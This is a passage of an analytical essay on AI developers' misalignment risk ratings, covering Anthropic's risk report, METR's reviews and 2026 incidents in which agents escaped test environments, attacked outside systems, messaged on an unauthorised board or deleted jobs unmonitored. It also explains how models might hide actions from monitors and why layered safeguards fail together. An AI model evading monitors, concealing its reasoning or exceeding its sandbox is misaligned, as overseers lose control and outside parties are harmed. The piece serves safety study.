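The third factor is the share of *harm* that gets past the safeguards, which may be very different from the share of *incidents* that does. Suppose there are ten incidents, nine of which would do 1 unit of harm each and one of which would do 91. The safeguards stop the nine small ones and miss the big one. A company that counts incidents will report that only 10% got through, and since the average incident does 10 units of harm, it will estimate the remaining harm at 1 unit per incident. The true figure is 91 units over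 ten incidents, or 9.1 per incident. A clever misaligned model would presumably hide its worst actions more carefully than its trivial ones, so we should expect roughly this mistake.

The safeguards' record can also mislead when the misalignment is unknown. The table needs the share unmitigated for cases where pervasive misalignment exists and the company has missed it, which means its tests and monitors have already failed once. Mowshowitz therefore disputes even Anthropic's cautious "somewhat likely", because he thinks a company is unlikely to have contained something it never detected.

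### If models can hide what they do

Most of the estimates depend on Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Anthropic uses this term for the ability to deliberately undermine the methods it uses to check and control its models. A model with this ability could plan and carry out something its developer would forbid without leaving any evidence.

The claim is so important because Anthropic's evidence is largely that it has looked for signs of severe misalignment in its models and found none. This is reassuring only to the extent that a misaligned model would be likely to show such signs.

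Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that 400 of 10,000 new models (4%) are pervasively misaligned. If misaligned models are bad at hiding it, so that training and testing expose 95% of them, 20 misaligned models will have clean records, along with the 9,600 aligned ones. A developer whose model has a clean record can then put the chance that it is misaligned at 20 in 9,620, or about 0.2%, the figure in the table.

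Now suppose misaligned models hide perfectly. All 400 have clean records, and the developer's clean record tells it nothing. The chance that its model is misaligned is still 4%. The safeguards also catch less, so let the share unmitigated rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The pervasive term becomes

0.04 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.018

and the total becomes

0.0005 + 0.018 + 0.0003 = 0.0188,

about fourteen times what it was. Every test result is the same as before. (The context-dependent term would probably rise as well, since the same failure would hide that kind of misalignment too.)

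A developer doesn't have to believe that Claim 1 is false for this to affect its rating. If it gives the claim a 90% chance of being true, its overall estimate should be

0.9 × 0.0013 + 0.1 × 0.0188 ≈ 0.003,

which is more than double the original total, and over half of it comes from the one-in-ten chance of being wrong about hiding. This is a respectable way to get from "very low" to "low" on the basis of uncertainty alone.

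Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 comes from tests of whether models can reason about a complicated plan without writing the reasoning down, leave incriminating thoughts out of what they do write, disguise their actions, and misbehave only at well-chosen moments. The models did poorly. But the first limitation Anthropic lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, since a model that was good at hiding could also hide that skill. Anthropic also accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, and expects it to become less true as models improve. Anthropic raised a similar concern ten weeks later, when it warned investors about models that conceal their objectives.

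The argument that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" shows the same dependence in a less obvious way. Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence:

- Experience with its earlier models suggests that such misalignment is "unlikely".
- Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".
- An examination of how the company trained these particular models also gives "somewhat unlikely".
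- The company's tests of their alignment give "unlikely".

None of the four lines of evidence is enough on its own to support "very unlikely." Together they can be, if each would probably have found the problem even when the others missed it. Four doctors who all read the same X-ray are hardly more convincing than one. The evidence from Anthropic's experience with its earlier models and from its tests of the new ones depends on misalignment having visible signs, so if Claim 1 is false, both fail.

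### When safeguards fail together

The same reasoning applies to the safeguards. Anthropic limits what its models can access, checks the code they write before using it, and has other AI models review much of their work. People examine the most worrying cases.

Suppose a developer has three safeguards and each misses 10% of dangerous actions. Out of 1,000 such actions, the first lets 100 through, the second lets through 10 of those, and the third lets through 1, so the three together miss 0.1%. This calculation makes layers attractive, but it works only if an action that got past the earlier safeguards is no more likely than any other to get past the next one.

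Suppose instead that half of each safeguard's misses have a shared cause. Each still misses 100 actions in 1,000, but 50 of those are the same for all three, perhaps because they use a disguise that none of the safeguards can recognise. Those 50 get past all three, and the remaining misses, which are independent, add only a fraction of one action. Together the safeguards now miss about 5% of actions, fifty times as many as before, although each would still get the same score if tested separately.

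Reliability engineers have a simple formula for this. If each safeguard misses a fraction *q* of dangerous actions, and a fraction β of those misses has a cause common to all three, the joint miss rate is approximately

β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)³.

With *q* at 10%, the first part of the formula takes over very quickly:

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | All three safeguards miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
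| 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.0% |

If just one miss in a hundred has a common cause, the failure rate doubles. A fourth safeguard with the same blind spot would barely lower the failure rate in the bottom row, but one that caught nine in ten of the disguised actions would cut it from 5% to about 0.5%. A developer deciding whether to add a safeguard therefore has to find out what the existing ones miss, because the new one's overall score doesn't show whether it would catch those actions.

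Aircraft designers know that a single event can disable every backup. In 1989 a DC-10 airliner over Iowa lost all three hydraulic systems at once when the fan disk in its tail engine broke apart and fragments cut their lines. The designers had provided three systems so that the crew could survive the loss of two.

For AI, the obvious counterpart to the fan disk is an ability to hide. A model that recognises tests and keeps its intentions out of its written reasoning can get past both the alignment tests and the monitors. There may also be subtler common causes. Claude models do much of the monitoring of other Claude models, and models that the same company trained in similar ways may overlook the same things. If Claim 1 holds, it rules out the worst of these shared failures, which is another reason so much of the report depends on it.

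Anthropic also argues that no single safeguard has to be very good, because a model would probably have to try many times to cause a catastrophe inside the company. Many of those attempts would be monitored, and the company would have to notice only one to start fixing the problem. If monitors had an independent 20% chance of catching each attempt, a model that made ten attempts would have only an 11% chance of going undetected (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107).

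The arithmetic is right if the attempts are independent, but a model that finds one good disguise will use it all ten times. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic already detects minor misbehaviour and tolerates it, so somebody has to recognise that a dangerous attempt, once caught, differs from the ordinary kind. He adds that Anthropic found its own July incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to go back through old records, even though those models had made no great effort to hide.

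### What a safety engineer would ask for

Much of the August report resembles a safety case for an aircraft or power station. It lists hazards, breaks large claims into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and states its limitations. Anthropic also published a review of the argument by Claude, which raised the concern that the company might be unintentionally training its models to do well on the alignment tests.

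Feakins and colleagues, who judge AI safety cases by the standards of these older industries, would first look at when in development the safety argument began. The case for an aircraft engine rests mainly on its design, but an AI developer tends to start with a finished model and look for reasons to trust it. On this view, most of Anthropic's evidence comes from testing finished models. Its examination of how it trained them is the closest it comes to a design argument, and that supports only "somewhat unlikely".

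Better paperwork wouldn't close that gap, because AI developers have no theory of training to match what metallurgists know about turbine blades.

The criticism is harder to answer for the safeguards, because people do design those. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic says it believes it should be possible to mitigate the risk of a model leaving hidden weaknesses in code, and that it would invest the necessary resources if required. A safety engineer would want that turned into a requirement with a stated trigger, a deadline and somebody responsible. Mowshowitz similarly asks when mitigation will be required, what it will take, and whether the company will commit to it in advance.

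In the older industries the safety case also stays open to revision until the machine is scrapped, whereas each of Anthropic's reports describes a single point in time. The August report describes the situation on 15 July and came out on 14 August. Mowshowitz thinks that delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Between reports, new models go through a shorter review before Anthropic's staff start to use them, and most of the evidence for that review comes from earlier versions of the model. The company was more careful with Model 2, which it first used only in places with better controls. Outside review comes later still. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which gives METR's assessment, was published on 20 October and is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

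### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind state the risk

OpenAI's best-known statements about misalignment in its recent models are measurements and comparisons. For example, it reported that the rate of flags halved for GPT-6 Astra on simulated coding work. A figure like that has a definite meaning, unlike the word "low". But it mainly concerns the probability that a model misbehaves, which is only one of the factors that Anthropic multiplies together. It leaves out how much harm the model could do and how much of that harm the safeguards would prevent. A developer can consider a model both better aligned and more dangerous, as happened with Mythos Preview.

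Google DeepMind's researchers have written more about strategy. Shah and colleagues' two lines of defence each reduce one term in Anthropic's equation. Training an aligned model lowers the probability, and monitoring and access controls lower the share of harm left unmitigated. But this plan doesn't show how large either number is now.

These differences make it hard to compare the companies from their own documents. A reader can't tell from a halved rate of flags at one company and a rating of "low" at another which company's models are more dangerous. METR tried assessing the companies together in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. The report looked at the AI agents these companies use internally, where most of Anthropic's eight pathways begin.

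## How accurate and how precise are the published risk ratings?

METR concluded that the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make such a deployment highly robust, so a company that went looking could presumably have shut it down. METR expected the agents' chances to improve substantially within months.

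Someone could prove that conclusion wrong by testing the agents. A rating of "very low" is harder to check, because a year without a catastrophe would be likely whether the true chance of one was 0.1% or 5%. Outsiders can still check whether the evidence supports the rating and whether the company's later discoveries fit what it said earlier.

### Three reviews by METR

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR read the report with and without redactions, saw samples from the alignment tests and interviewed key staff. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion and with its judgement on each of the nine routes to catastrophe in the report.

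METR only "mostly" agreed with two of the three general claims supporting the conclusion: that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR thought the model might do simple misaligned reasoning, almost by instinct, that Anthropic's tests wouldn't reveal. This possibility slightly lowered METR's confidence in the conclusion. The final review lists 9 minor and 3 significant problems, down from 17 and 6 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them in the meantime.

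In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but with more reservations than before. It found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis. It mainly disagreed about how well the alignment tests could detect misalignment, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested, and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew about. METR said its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

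The third review went worse for Anthropic. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assessed the part of the February risk report on AI automating research. According to METR, Anthropic had rated that risk very low mainly because of a survey of 16 of its staff. METR objected to the survey's size, framing and coarse questions, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters when each answer is 6% of the sample.

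METR decided that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It accepted the rating anyway, because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. The rating was probably right, but Anthropic hadn't published good enough grounds for it, and a correct guess doesn't meet the standard that people should assert only what they have grounds for.

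In both 2026 reviews, METR's agreement depended partly on an absence of bad news and on what the companies let it see and say. In the four-company assessment, any participant could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell from the published report whether another company took part and left. Participants could also remove non-public details. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected these decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but a reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

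Anthropic has since given METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). That makes it harder for Anthropic to choose what the researchers see.

### What the ratings missed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's working systems. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 700 agents had attacked the company over six days, where earlier accounts had suggested one or two. METR also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The incident was close to what METR had called plausible in the spring.

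Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. In a letter to Anthropic, the American congressman Casar (2026) points to OpenAI's admission that one of its teams had noticed the unauthorised messages in late May. Nobody escalated the warning. The period that the outside groups were asked to examine began about six weeks after this first sign.

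Anthropic started going through its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity exercises. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, a break-in in January that the company didn't discover until August. While collecting transcripts to give to METR, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed, and one of them recorded the break-in. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

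The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose risk Anthropic rated "very low" in February. In March, METR found that model's weeks of uneventful public use reassuring. METR was right about the public version, which had safeguards that Anthropic leaves off for this kind of test. But anyone who said there had been no major incident could only mean that nobody had noticed one.

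| 2026 | Event | Anthropic's misalignment rating at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems, and nobody notices | Very low |
| February | Anthropic publishes its reports on Opus 4.6 | Very low |
| March | METR agrees with the rating | Very low |
| April | Anthropic rates Mythos Preview; another break-in goes unnoticed | Very low, but higher than before |
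| July | OpenAI discloses its incident; Anthropic finds three of its own | Very low |
| August | Anthropic publishes its new risk report; it also finds the January incident | Low |
| September | Anthropic withdraws part of its July explanation | Low |

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The test instructions had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, and Claude seemed to believe that the systems it attacked were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic thought Claude had interpreted strong evidence to the contrary in a biased way and had recklessly pursued its task even when this could do harm. The company regretted making "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude had said.

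One hopeful detail from July also looked weaker after further tests. The newest of the three models had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, which Anthropic cited as a reason for cautious optimism. When researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic now says the original outcome may have been luck.

The strongest evidence against the earlier ratings is Anthropic's admission that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company has since rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulated tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation represents real behaviour.

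According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute, saw similar behaviour when it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in late July. It tested several models and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets, for a total of 19 actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

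The ratings are about catastrophes, and none of this was one. A rating of "very low" could still be correct after all four of Anthropic's incidents, in which each model kept to its assigned exercise. The incidents weaken the evidence for the rating more than the rating itself, because Anthropic had relied on tests that missed this behaviour.

### Was it new evidence?

The change from "very low" to "low" can be read favourably. Anthropic raised the rating within three weeks of finding the first incidents, although it did not think its arguments required the change. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that senior people argued both for and against the increase. Anthropic had presented its ratings as open to revision, and a company that only wanted to look safe would have left this one alone. The incidents also took place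 in tests without the usual safeguards, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic says its new live monitors catch such behaviour reliably, although another new set of monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

The unfavourable reading begins with the January transcript. A revisable claim deserves credit for changing when new evidence arrives, but this evidence was already in Anthropic's records when the February report came out. Somebody looked through those records later because a competitor had announced an accident. Before Anthropic disclosed the January incident, Casar wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would have caught the other incidents. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

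The August report contains a clearer case of a rating that was too low when Anthropic published it, though for biological weapons rather than misalignment. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology didn't run on its platforms for human feedback, where about 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it still retroactively raised its February rating for this danger from "very low" to "low". It also said that the discovery made other unknown problems of the same kind more likely.

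Some of these weaknesses were in incident tracking and training data filtering, two areas where METR had asked for improvement in October 2025. In 2026, Anthropic found the incidents it had overlooked. It also found that filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of its training data hadn't worked for several generations of models.

Anthropic was candid in August, but its confidence in February was partly unfounded. The August report can still be a good revision. If a forecaster's estimates are sound, nobody should be able to predict whether the next correction will be up or down. Anthropic has raised its ratings too few times to show a bias, especially as its models became more capable over the same period. Several more upward corrections to ratings it had already published would be more worrying, because they would suggest that it habitually starts too low.

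### A critic who liked the report

The Next Web notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, had the power to demand an outside review of the August report but hadn't used it. METR reviewed the section on misalignment in October. By then Mowshowitz had published his own assessment, which goes through the report claim by claim.

He accepts more of it than his tone suggests. He agrees that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely, given how Anthropic defines it, and that the known kinds of misalignment probably won't cause a catastrophe. He also guesses that the company is right about misalignment that appears only in narrow circumstances, though he finds its argument weak because it relies on little more than the company's experience. He is much less convinced by the safeguards, and sees no good reason to think Anthropic could limit the damage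 if Model 2 copied itself out of the company's computers.

After reading Anthropic's argument, Mowshowitz was slightly less confident that the risk was low. He assumed that Anthropic had presented its best case, and he had expected a stronger one. He thinks "very low" would be misleading at best, and he leans towards "medium".

Yet Mowshowitz calls himself "a big fan of this report". Anthropic disclosed embarrassing failures it could have kept to itself. For example, it had accidentally let its models' private reasoning influence their rewards in some training, including about 5% of the training episodes for Mythos Preview. This makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least this bad, but he hadn't expected Anthropic to admit to them all. On balance, the report made him think somewhat better of the company.

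His praise is warranted only if Anthropic did not leave out the worst incidents. The company removed one incident from the public version. The Next Web reports that Claude reviewed the full draft at Anthropic's request, called that incident one of the most informative about alignment, and argued that the company could have published a version of it.

rud.is likewise finds the ratings the least interesting part of the report and the accounts of failures the most useful. In one of these, an agent that no monitor was watching deleted a large number of computing jobs, and people discovered it only because the jobs were gone. An outsider can learn from this how far the monitoring reached. Nobody could work that out from the word "low".

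### How low is "very low"?

Mowshowitz points out that the risk terms have no strict definition. Anthropic's "low" and his "medium" could both mean a 2% chance of catastrophe, and if both said "low", they could still mean probabilities a hundred times apart. Even careful readers treat the terms as interchangeable. METR's 2025 review describes Anthropic's conclusion as "very low" risk in some places and "low" in others, and METR agrees with it both times. Less than ten months later, the change from one term to the other was the main news about Anthropic's report.

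The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments, deals with this problem by publishing a scale on which "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the scale in a study published in 2014, with samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. They asked people what probability each of several sentences from the panel's reports conveyed. People tended to give answers closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they thought "very unlikely" events were likelier than the panel meant. Their answers came closer to the official meaning when the sentences also gave the numerical range.

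Those readers were interpreting words with an official definition, which "very low risk" lacks. The phrase is also even more ambiguous because risk combines probability with severity. A 9% chance of rain is very low, but hardly anyone would describe a 9% chance of catastrophe that way. A reader can't tell whether the company's limit for "very low" is 1%, 0.1% or something else.

Anthropic does use numbers for one danger. In the section on new biological weapons, as Mowshowitz reports, it estimates that each group able to attempt such a weapon has a 1% to 10% chance of trying. An attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a successful weapon has a 5% to 20% chance of being used in a decade. Multiplying the low figures, and then the high ones, gives the range for each group:

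0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

The overall estimates he quotes for the risk from ten such groups run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, which shows how little anyone knows. Critics can also dispute specific figures. Mowshowitz thinks 5% to 20% is far too low for the last step, because dangerous organisms can escape by accident. Anyone who agrees can put in a higher figure and see how much the total changes.

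Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that companies should do this for every danger. Their essay is part of the MIRI series whose authors speak only for themselves. They examined five companies' safety frameworks in the spring of 2025, before any risk reports existed. No framework stated how much residual risk the company would accept or set up a process for estimating any probabilities.

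Collman and colleagues also object to small omissions in the wording. Where Google DeepMind's framework describes protections for models that "pose" severe risks, for example, they insert "we assess to" before "pose", because the company can act only on what its tests detect. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield. The frameworks explain how to avoid the mines that a company can detect, and some describe efforts to build better detectors, but they make almost no allowance for mines that nobody can detect yet. In practice, this treats the risk from those mines as zero, whereas more established industries assume that they have probably missed something.

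The risk reports address part of this charge. Anthropic now includes unknown misalignment in its estimate and discusses how its argument could be wrong. But it still gives its overall rating in words, and the January incident shows that it had missed something. Collman and colleagues go further and suspect that companies avoid numbers because an honest total would expose how reckless they are. That is possible, but a company might also avoid numbers because it doesn't have good ones. Collman and colleagues reply that sound engineering requires a number even when the number is a guess.

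They give NASA as an example of an organisation that publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure. NASA's history also shows the harm false precision can do. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the investigating commission, found that managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers had put it nearer 1 in 100. The managers' figure had little evidence behind it, but it looked calculated. If an AI company announced a 0.03% risk of catastrophe, people would repeat the figure without its caveats and assume that somebody had measured it. A range published with the reasons for its width would do less harm.

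Still, NASA's number had one advantage over "very low", because events could show that it was wrong. The shuttle flew 135 missions and NASA lost two orbiters, or about one every 68 flights. AI developers can't wait for several catastrophes to test an estimate of catastrophic risk. But they could publish forecasts of smaller failures that happen often enough to count. For example, they could estimate the chance that they will discover within six months that one of their models has broken into someone else's systems. If Anthropic had made that forecast in February, readers could have checked it by the end of July.

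## Would demanding solved alignment lead developers to overclaim?

According to premise 4, demanding a solution rewards any developer willing to claim one falsely. Whether developers would actually do so probably depends on how much they would gain from the false claim, how likely someone is to expose it, and what would happen to them if it were exposed.

### What a false claim is worth

Suppose a government lets a company release a powerful model only if the company declares that it has solved alignment. The release is worth 100 to the company, in any units. Outsiders can barely check the declaration, so a false one has a 10% chance of exposure, and the penalty is 500. An honest company that hasn't solved alignment waits at the gate and gets nothing. A dishonest one goes through and can expect

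100 − 0.1 × 500 = 50,

so lying pays. It stops paying if the penalty is above 1,000, which is the gain divided by the chance of exposure. Better checking has the same effect. With the penalty still at 500, a false claim loses money on average once the chance of exposure is above 20%.

Competition increases the temptation to lie. If a rival meets the requirement by lying and takes customers worth 50 from a company that waits, that company gains 150 by lying too, and the penalty must exceed 1,500 to deter it.

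Suppose the government instead asks for an acceptable risk, and approves any company that estimates its model's chance of causing a catastrophe at below 1%. A company that privately believes the chance is 4% gets a payoff of nothing if it reports 4% and 100 if it reports 0.9%. It has the same temptation to lie as before, and is probably less likely to get caught, because almost nothing that happens afterwards could show that 0.9% was a lie. The figures in the table are invented.

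| What the company falsely says | Chance of exposure | Expected value if the penalty is 500 | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We have solved alignment" | 10% | 50 | 1,000 |
| "The risk is 0.9%" | 2% | 90 | 5,000 |
| Either, with good outside checking | 50% | −150 | 200 |

So the wording of the demand matters less than checking and penalties, but it does make some difference. If three companies out of ten honestly believe their risk is below 1%, those three can pass the second gate without lying. No company can honestly pass the first gate, so all ten are tempted to overclaim, and any that pass have done so.

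But if a government knows that nobody can yet show that a model is aligned, it can easily catch liars by treating any claim of success as false until the company proves it. Premise 4 therefore rests on the odd assumption that a government would demand a solution and then believe the first company that claims to have one.

The second gate is also easier to get through without deliberately lying. When a company's staff honestly disagree about a risk, its managers can side with the optimists. Karnofsky described this kind of pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments under its old policy, and OpenAI faced a public dispute about a similar judgement in February 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards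 against misalignment at that level, and a watchdog called the Midas Project accused the company of releasing the model without them.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It judged from substitute tests and its own experts' opinion that this model couldn't, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. OpenAI may have read its own rule correctly, but it decided what the rule meant, chose the tests and judged the results, and each decision favoured release.

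### Who says alignment is solved?

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an independent researcher who used to work on AI safety at FAR AI and Redwood Research, comes closest. In a description of the projects he would like to supervise, he writes that "alignment is solved for models in the current paradigm." According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he quit his job because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work.

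He gives his reasons in his essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, but warns that he isn't fully convinced. He observes that as developers have trained models harder, the models have mostly become better at following their developers' intentions. This runs against the old fear that training a model hard on an imperfect target would give it aims that people don't share. He thinks models learn what is good and bad from the human writing in their pre-training, and that a little further training pushes them towards the good. Developers could then use each aligned model to help align the next.

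Garriga-Alonso also reinterprets some well-known evidence of misbehaviour. In an experiment by Apollo Research, a model acting as a stock trader received an illegal tip, traded on it and covered this up. He thinks the model had inferred that its managers wanted the trade but didn't want to say so. When the researchers' instructions strongly discouraged such trades, the model almost never made them. He is also encouraged by an experiment in which Cundy and Gleave trained a model against a simple lie detector and cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%.

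The objection Garriga-Alonso takes most seriously is that today's models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He answers that such models would also be too weak to hide a plot from their written reasoning, and nobody has seen them plotting to take over the world. This answer has weakened since he wrote it. Pachocki has since reported that OpenAI can rely less and less on written reasoning, partly because models are getting better at manipulating it. The break-ins of 2026 don't refute Garriga-Alonso's view that models try to do what they think people want, since Anthropic's models at least kept to their assigned exercises. But the break-ins are hard to reconcile with calling alignment "solved" if alignment also covers the means a model uses.

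Garriga-Alonso also limits his own claim, granting that the best reasons for doubt concern future models, which developers will train much more heavily on results alone. Those models may also keep learning while people use them, and he calls keeping them aligned as they learn an unsolved problem. Simon Lermen disagrees with him in *Will we get alignment by default?*, arguing that current methods are too weak to scale and that people may get only one attempt. Garriga-Alonso expects many attempts, because he doesn't think any single new model will be far enough ahead of the others to seize control.

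David Dalrymple, whose proposal for guaranteed safe AI would require a proof, has also become more optimistic. Transformer reports that in January he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes any further progress on alignment. He now considers current models more aligned than he had expected. He hasn't said that the problem is solved, and the new figure would still alarm most people. He revised a stated risk when the evidence changed, as defenders of risk language want developers to do.

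Other researchers accept some of the good news but not the conclusion. Leike told Transformer that alignment researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet, and Hubinger agrees. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says basic methods of using AI to help supervise AI have worked better than he expected, but he expects many things to break down once models are far beyond human ability. He also thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. He has written that political will, international coordination and a lot of investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%.

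None of these people would get a model approved for release by calling alignment solved. Garriga-Alonso has no frontier model to sell, and he suspects that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it look bigger rather than solved. OpenAI and Anthropic, which do have models to sell, have both said publicly that alignment is unsolved. So people who argue for risk language are comparing what these companies say with a claim the companies aren't making. But this doesn't refute premise 4, because no government has yet made solved alignment a condition of releasing a model.

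### OpenAI's four-year deadline

When OpenAI announced its superalignment team in July 2023, it set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, by July 2027, though it said success wasn't guaranteed. It pledged the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Ten months later the team's two leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. People familiar with the matter told Fortune that the team had never received the computing power.

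This is poor evidence for premise 4. OpenAI wasn't responding to a demand, because nobody had made solving alignment a condition of anything. It also never claimed to have succeeded. It set itself an ambitious target, and in the same announcement it admitted that its existing methods would fail for superintelligence.

The episode suggests that a company can attract attention and talented staff by promising a solution, then drop the promise with few consequences. But it also shows an advantage of talking about solutions. OpenAI named a date and an amount of computing power, so outsiders could tell when it fell short. They will find it much harder to tell whether the company has kept its later promise to learn from each release.

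### Lie, wait or move the gate

People who want to keep the demand for a solution expect the opposite, that a developer who can't meet it will have to wait. Drug regulation works roughly like this. Since 1962, American law has required companies to show that a new drug is effective before they sell it. Some companies have cheated, but most don't just claim that their drugs work, because the regulator examines the trials. They run the trials and give up on many of the drugs.

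A demand for solved alignment would need an examiner of this kind, but the job would be harder. Drug regulators know what a successful trial looks like, whereas nobody has agreed what a company would have to produce to show that it had solved alignment. An older essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, predicted that the evidence would be ambiguous, leaving people either to gamble on superhuman AI or to block it. If the burden of proof is on developers, they have to wait as long as the evidence is ambiguous. That makes the demand attractive to people who fear the gamble, and very expensive for developers whose models are in fact safe.

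So far, companies have mostly set their own conditions, so they can also change them instead of making a false claim or stopping development. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it gave up its unilateral promise of acceptable absolute risk.

Greenblatt expected something like this. He has considered a standard between "solved" and "acceptable", which he calls a **high-assurance safety case**. This is a thorough, auditable argument that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. He suggests a total chance below 0.25% over the company's lifetime as a possible threshold, which is well short of proof but far stricter than a rating of "low".

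He thinks that if a company builds AI that outperforms the best human experts within four years, it has less than a 20% chance of producing such a case for it. The company would have to protect the model's weights from the most capable governments in the world. It would also have to rule out scheming, and he doesn't think existing tests could do so. In an optimistic scenario, which he gives about a 15% chance, all the available evidence is favourable and brings his estimate of scheming down to around 3%. The company would then need further evidence thirteen times as likely to appear if the AI is safe as if it isn't:

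odds of 3 to 97, divided by 13, give a probability of about 0.24%.

Monitoring and restricting the AI might provide most of that improvement. But Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that these methods can't achieve even a tenfold improvement unless the company makes sacrifices that would leave it uncompetitive.

He doesn't expect companies to stop when they fail to make the case, because the pause could last for years and would leave them unable to compete. He often wouldn't want a relatively careful company to stop, since it could use its models to reduce the danger from less careful companies. He doubts that companies would pause even if they thought they were imposing a 5% existential risk every year. He thinks some people in AI safety have been counting on a pause that won't happen.

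Greenblatt's threshold also shows that developers can be tempted to overclaim even when a standard doesn't require alignment to be "solved". His standard is a numerical level of risk, yet if he is right, almost no company could honestly meet it in the time available. If a government made it compulsory and checked carelessly, companies would make the same false declarations as they would if it demanded a solution. If the government checked carefully, it would wait a long time for companies to meet the standard. Fewer companies would be tempted to lie about meeting a 5% threshold, but only because more of them could meet it.

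### What a false statement costs

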